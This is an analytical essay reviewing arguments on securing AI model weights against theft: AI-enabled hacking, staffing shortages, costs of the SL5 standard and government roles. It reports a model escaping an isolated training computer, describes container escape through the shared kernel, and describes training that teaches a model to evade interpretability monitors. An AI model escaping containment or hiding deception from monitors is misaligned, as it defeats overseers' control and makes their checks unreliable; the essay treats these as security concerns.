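Ladish told Filan in 2024 that he expected AI systems to do more hacking as they became more powerful. He was more confident about this than about biological weapons, because a hacker mostly needs knowledge, and can run experiments cheaply and see at once whether they worked. He didn't know whether attackers or defenders would gain more, but he thought much would depend on whether companies could fix flaws in the software they use as fast as attackers found them. In his first security job he had helped scan thousands of computers for flaws that already had fixes. Someone still had to install each fix, and in a large company changing one program can break another.

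His prediction about hacking has come true. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of zero-days in tests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point*. Mythos also found a flaw that five million earlier tests of the same line of code had missed.

To steal a model, an intruder who has broken into a developer's network must still copy terabytes of weights without being noticed. A developer that watches its network closely may therefore stop the theft even if it could not keep the intruder out.

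Hacking by AI systems could also weaken Ladish's argument that states have to choose their targets. He assumed that zero-days are expensive and that using one risks losing it. If an AI system can find replacements cheaply, a state loses little when a defender discovers a zero-day it has used, and it can attack many more organisations.

Defenders can use the same systems to find flaws first, but they still have to patch them. When Anthropic announced Mythos's discoveries on 7 April 2026, 99% of the zero-days remained undefended, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This suggests that AI can find flaws much faster than companies can fix them, though the figure doesn't measure how quickly companies patched the flaws after the announcement.

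AI may also blur the distinction between criminals and states that RAND's levels depend on. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, Anthropic concludes from cases of misuse that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. If so, a company that meets RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 may no longer be safe from the criminals that SL3 is supposed to stop.

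Ladish thought a developer could still defend itself against an AI system that was somewhat better at hacking than the best humans. It could disconnect its most important machines from the internet and add enough other barriers that the system couldn't get out by exploiting software flaws alone. He worried more about an extremely persuasive AI system. A human spy is unlikely to talk several colleagues into helping, but an AI system that works with the whole staff every day might, and the staff can't avoid contact with it because they need to use it.

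## Who would do the work, and who would pay for it?

Even well-understood defences need skilled people to build and run them, and some effective altruists were worried about finding those people before Ladish and Heim wrote their essay. The essay follows up a June 2019 post, *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, which argued that too few security experts were working to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs), meaning risks of worldwide disaster (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019). Zabel and Muehlhauser both worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

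### The shortage predicted in 2019

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and other hackers to attack leading AI projects, and briefly made the argument about theft that Ladish and Heim later expanded. Zabel and Muehlhauser also worried about biology, because a researcher's list of the weak points in a country's defences against disease, written in order to fix them, is also useful to an attacker.

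Their main evidence for a shortage was that they had failed to hire anyone. Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help its grantees in February 2018, and 16 months later it still hadn't found one. Senior professionals told them it was a "seller's market", in which the best people could choose between interesting jobs with six- or seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy was offering an unusual job with less prestige. It didn't know the field well enough to judge candidates easily, and it was wary of showing a new employee where its grantees were vulnerable.

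An employer with those handicaps might struggle in any market, so the failed search is weak evidence about AI companies, which can offer more money and more conventional jobs. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought there were openings for about 3 to 15 security experts focused on GCRs, mostly in AI. They thought that within ten years the number would probably exceed 25, and could plausibly exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much worse.

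Ladish had given feedback on the 2019 post, but he and Heim added little to what it said about careers. They promised a sequel on how to tell whether a security career is a good idea, how to move toward one, and how other people working on AI risk could learn security skills. The sequel was not on Ladish's list of EA Forum posts in early 2026, and it doesn't seem to have appeared anywhere else.

The closest thing to it is a career review by Jarrah Bloomfield, with a contribution from Ladish, for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with roots in effective altruism. Bloomfield suggests trying free online exercises, then spending a few years somewhere with good security, such as a technology company or a bank, before moving to a smaller organisation that can't train beginners. The review has much less for an alignment researcher who wants to learn some security without changing careers.

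One reader of the review asked why organisations couldn't just hire ordinary professionals and explain what they needed. Someone replied that a company with altruistic goals had tried this and had explained its culture clearly, but its contractors still wrote a security policy warning staff not to cost the company a sale. The reader concluded that a few consultants who could brief contractors might be enough. That could work for a small charity, but an AI developer defending itself against states needs its own people, because it has to change how most of its staff work every day.

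### Has the shortage eased?

Anthropic's security team grew quickly after Ladish left. He said in his February 2024 talk that it had gone from two part-time people to a few dozen and planned to double again soon, and in April he told Filan that it had 30. About 100 people had also come to an event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Anthropic alone had more security staff than the 25 that Zabel and Muehlhauser had forecast for the whole field, but they counted only jobs focused on catastrophic risks, and some of Anthropic's 30 presumably did more routine work.

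80,000 Hours reported in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (April 2023) that AI companies often described information security roles as very important but difficult to fill. In an older interview included in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky called security hiring "a nightmare". When he asked one professional to look out for candidates, the person laughed at him and said that everyone asked that, and that all the good people already had exciting jobs that paid a fortune for very little work.

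Karnofsky was probably describing the same search as Zabel and Muehlhauser, so his story adds little to theirs, but his point about timing is more useful. People had told him that AI companies could hire the best security professionals once they needed them. He replied that a great team needs years to make a company secure, because it has to change the company's culture and habits. He thought AI might eventually become important enough for the companies to hire all the best people, but that this was still a long way off.

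By late 2026 the companies were hiring people they might once have found hard to attract. According to Constantin, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security in August 2025. It has since recruited from the CIA. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told investors that people using false identities keep applying to work there, which gives it good reason to watch them. But a few senior recruits don't show that there are enough experts for everyone, and each one who leaves an intelligence agency can no longer help from the government's side.

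80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, *AI security*, still describes the field as "short on people across the board". It says the need is greatest in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking that AI developers keep to agreements), and that the field has far more junior people than senior ones. 80,000 Hours now recommends the work mainly to people who already have security experience, because they can learn about AI faster than AI specialists can learn security. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* also calls for more people to protect models from theft and tampering, but says that testing AI systems' hacking abilities is relatively well resourced. *We need non-cybersecurity people too*, by a mentor to people in technology careers, warns against an oversupply of cybersecurity professionals and calls for more infrastructure specialists.

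The field seems to lack experienced people in a few specialities, and many more beginners wouldn't help much. But nearly all the evidence for this comes from people who are trying to recruit. In March 2025, 91 of the 825 jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board were in security, but that doesn't show how long employers took to fill them.

Ladish's guess about expertise also suggests that the number of security staff matters less than their skill. He told Filan that security staff at an ordinary company might know 20% of what an AI developer needs, and the best people at Google perhaps 70%. The remaining 30% would take new research. He called these figures a rough sense, but they explain why he thinks money alone can't buy SL5.

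### The security mindset

Ladish and Heim think alignment researchers should learn the security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, even if they never work in security. They took the idea from two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk. Someone with this mindset fixes the failures they can imagine, but also distrusts a design with a general weakness even when they can't see how anyone would exploit it.

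They think this matters for AGI because its developers will deal with a powerful system they don't understand. Such a system might search through far more possibilities than its designers considered and find one that breaks their assumptions, much as a hacker would. They give two examples of researchers failing to apply the mindset but don't explain what is wrong in either.

In one example, a developer worries that a code-writing model might be a security threat but decides that running it in a Docker container is safe enough. A container is software that separates a program from the rest of the computer, but the program still shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, and a flaw in that core could let the program escape. The developer doesn't know how capable the model is, but is assuming it can't find such a flaw. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's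 Mythos escaped during training from a computer that was supposed to isolate it.

The other example involves interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine what is happening inside a model. The tools repeatedly show that a model makes statements it internally represents as false, so the developer uses their output to train the model to stop. The model can improve its score by making fewer false statements or by representing them in a way the tools can't recognise, and the training rewards both equally. If the tools flagged 100 false statements before training and 5 afterwards, the model may now make only 5, or it may still make 100, with 95 going undetected. The developer can no longer use the tools to find out which, because the training may have taught the model to evade them.

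Both examples are convincing, and a researcher could learn from them without having defended a network. Ladish and Heim go further and suggest that more contact with security professionals would improve alignment research. Their only evidence for this is the similarity of the problems, and they admit that the mindset is hard to learn and harder to teach.

### What a company would pay for

Even a company that could hire everyone it needed might not want to pay for SL5. Ladish thinks self-interest is enough to get a developer to SL3, and perhaps in some cases to SL4, because its weights are valuable property. He doesn't think it is enough for SL5, because a theft would hurt the company much less than it could hurt the world. He told Filan that if someone had stolen GPT-4, OpenAI would have survived and trained its next model. Filan pointed out that if the thief had been North Korea, OpenAI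 might not have lost any revenue, because North Koreans weren't going to pay for GPT-4 anyway.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and externalities are common in security. The security expert Bruce Schneier told 80,000 Hours that the problems he deals with are more often economic than technical. Telephone companies could have filtered spam, for example, but had nothing to gain from doing so. Spam became manageable only when a few email providers grew large enough to benefit from solving it. That won't happen with AI theft, because even the largest AI company would bear only a small part of the cost of a worldwide catastrophe.

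Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Suppose two developers have $3 billion each. If one spends $1 billion on SL5, it has $2 billion left for everything else, while a rival that skips SL5 has the full $3 billion. Ladish expected at least some companies to skip SL5 for that advantage, and called the result a tragedy of the commons.

He also said he didn't have a well-calibrated estimate, and the argument depends heavily on the number. If SL5 took a tenth of the budget, the rival would have only about 11% more to spend. The share might also fall as companies grow, since a developer that buys ten times as many chips doesn't need ten times as many background checks. If the bill stayed at $1 billion while both budgets rose to $30 billion, the rival's advantage would shrink to about 3%.

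The disruption to work may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. To protect someone against the most capable states, Ladish would start by giving them a separate phone for secure work, with no email or social media, and would be extremely strict about the software on all their devices. He thought a physically isolated site would help too, but researchers who can earn millions of dollars a year probably don't want to move to the desert to work at one. If such restrictions made a careful developer's staff 10% less productive, on top of the cost of SL5, the rival's advantage would rise from 1.5 to about 1.67. Growing wouldn't solve this, because the restrictions would slow new staff too.

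Former White House official Brianna Rosen thinks stronger security would require OpenAI and Anthropic to cut systems off from outside networks and restrict what employees can see, which could slow the development of their models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brundage disagrees that protection against states would slow research too much to be worth it, though he calls that view reasonable. He considers weights especially worth protecting. Guarding them should also interrupt less work than guarding the code, because far more employees use the code.

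One LessWrong reader of the 2022 essay expected companies to deal with theft by buying insurance. The reader thought this would be fairly affordable, since film studios spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that anyone can copy. Another reader answered that insurance might cover a company's financial losses, but nobody would sell insurance against existential risk, and it wouldn't work if they did.

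Some professionals do think about AI theft this way. In the discussion under Bloomfield's review, one commenter described asking a large technology company's security chief about the harm that stolen AI could do to the world. The security chief recommended that AI companies buy cyber insurance. When the commenter objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign government from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens, the security chief's first reaction was that nobody could sue the company for that. An insurer might require better security before selling a policy, but only enough to limit the claims it would have to pay.

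### Bringing in the government

Ladish concluded that developers are very unlikely to reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. He thinks governments employ the best attackers, who could show a company whether its defences would survive a real state operation. Governments can also put armed guards around a data centre. Without guards, he said, it doesn't matter how good the network security is, because someone could walk in and take the hard drives. Governments also have experience vetting staff and catching spies, while hiring laws limit what a private employer can ask.

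But he didn't want to hand the whole problem to the government. Hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI, and he thinks most of the best defenders work for technology companies, which can pay them more. AI companies also understand their own systems better, and will need that knowledge if they want to use AI for defence. He therefore proposed a public-private partnership, but admitted that he had no clear plan for one. The government might secure the data centres, or nationalise part of the industry.

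Ladish was also "quite worried" about a government having sole control of such a powerful technology, given how governments have abused power in the past. He thinks security would be easier with fewer AI projects, because each one gives attackers another chance and some will always be less secure than others. But having fewer projects would also make it easier for a government to control them all. Ladish said the partnership would need ways to hold the government accountable, but didn't suggest any.

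The US government can already intervene forcefully without a partnership. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2026 it cited national security and made Anthropic disable Fable, the public version of Mythos, a few days after release. The dispute was about what the public could do with the model, not about theft, but it suggests Ladish was right to worry about how much power the government would have.

Cooperation on a smaller scale has begun. An organisation called Security Level 5 has advertised on Effective Altruism's website for people to work with AI companies and the government on designing data centres that meet the SL5 standard.

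### Should governments require better security?

A government could also deal with the tragedy of the commons by making every developer meet the same standard. A careful company would then be at no disadvantage to its domestic rivals, although foreign companies not covered by the rule would keep their advantage.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if governments license the training of the most advanced models, they should require minimum security. He said they should arguably go further and treat all AI models as top-secret information, which would mean keeping them on isolated networks. He didn't think developers had to move into the NSA's buildings, which his interviewer had suggested, because a company could probably copy whatever the NSA does well. In the same collection of interviews, Tantum Collins, who has worked on AI policy at the White House, agreed that strict security requirements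 could win support from people who disagree about most other AI policy.

Former officials have since made similar demands. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, who was a deputy national security adviser and led intelligence operations at the NSA, said in December 2026 that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. RAND's 2026 paper on research know-how calls protecting that know-how a matter of national security as well as commercial interest. By RAND's figures, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a thief who stole two years' worth of improvements could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power.

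The main argument against relying on rules is that companies may comply with them without becoming secure. Bloomfield warns that many organisations have security teams mainly to satisfy regulators, and that this often produces "security theatre", measures that look protective but achieve little. Ladish told Filan that American defence contractors have to meet strict government requirements and still get hacked. 80,000 Hours thinks regulation alone won't be enough, and wants entrepreneurs to build tools that make good security easier to adopt.

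The EU and California already have laws on AI developers' security, though neither law requires SL5. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to have adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware they run on. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights.

Companies would struggle to meet a rule requiring SL5, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level. A rule requiring only SL3 would be easier to enforce, but if Ladish is right about incentives, it would mostly make companies do what they already had reason to do. To get them to SL5, a government would probably have to set a deadline some years away and help pay for the necessary research. Ladish wanted to combine public and private resources, but he didn't say how much taxpayers should pay.
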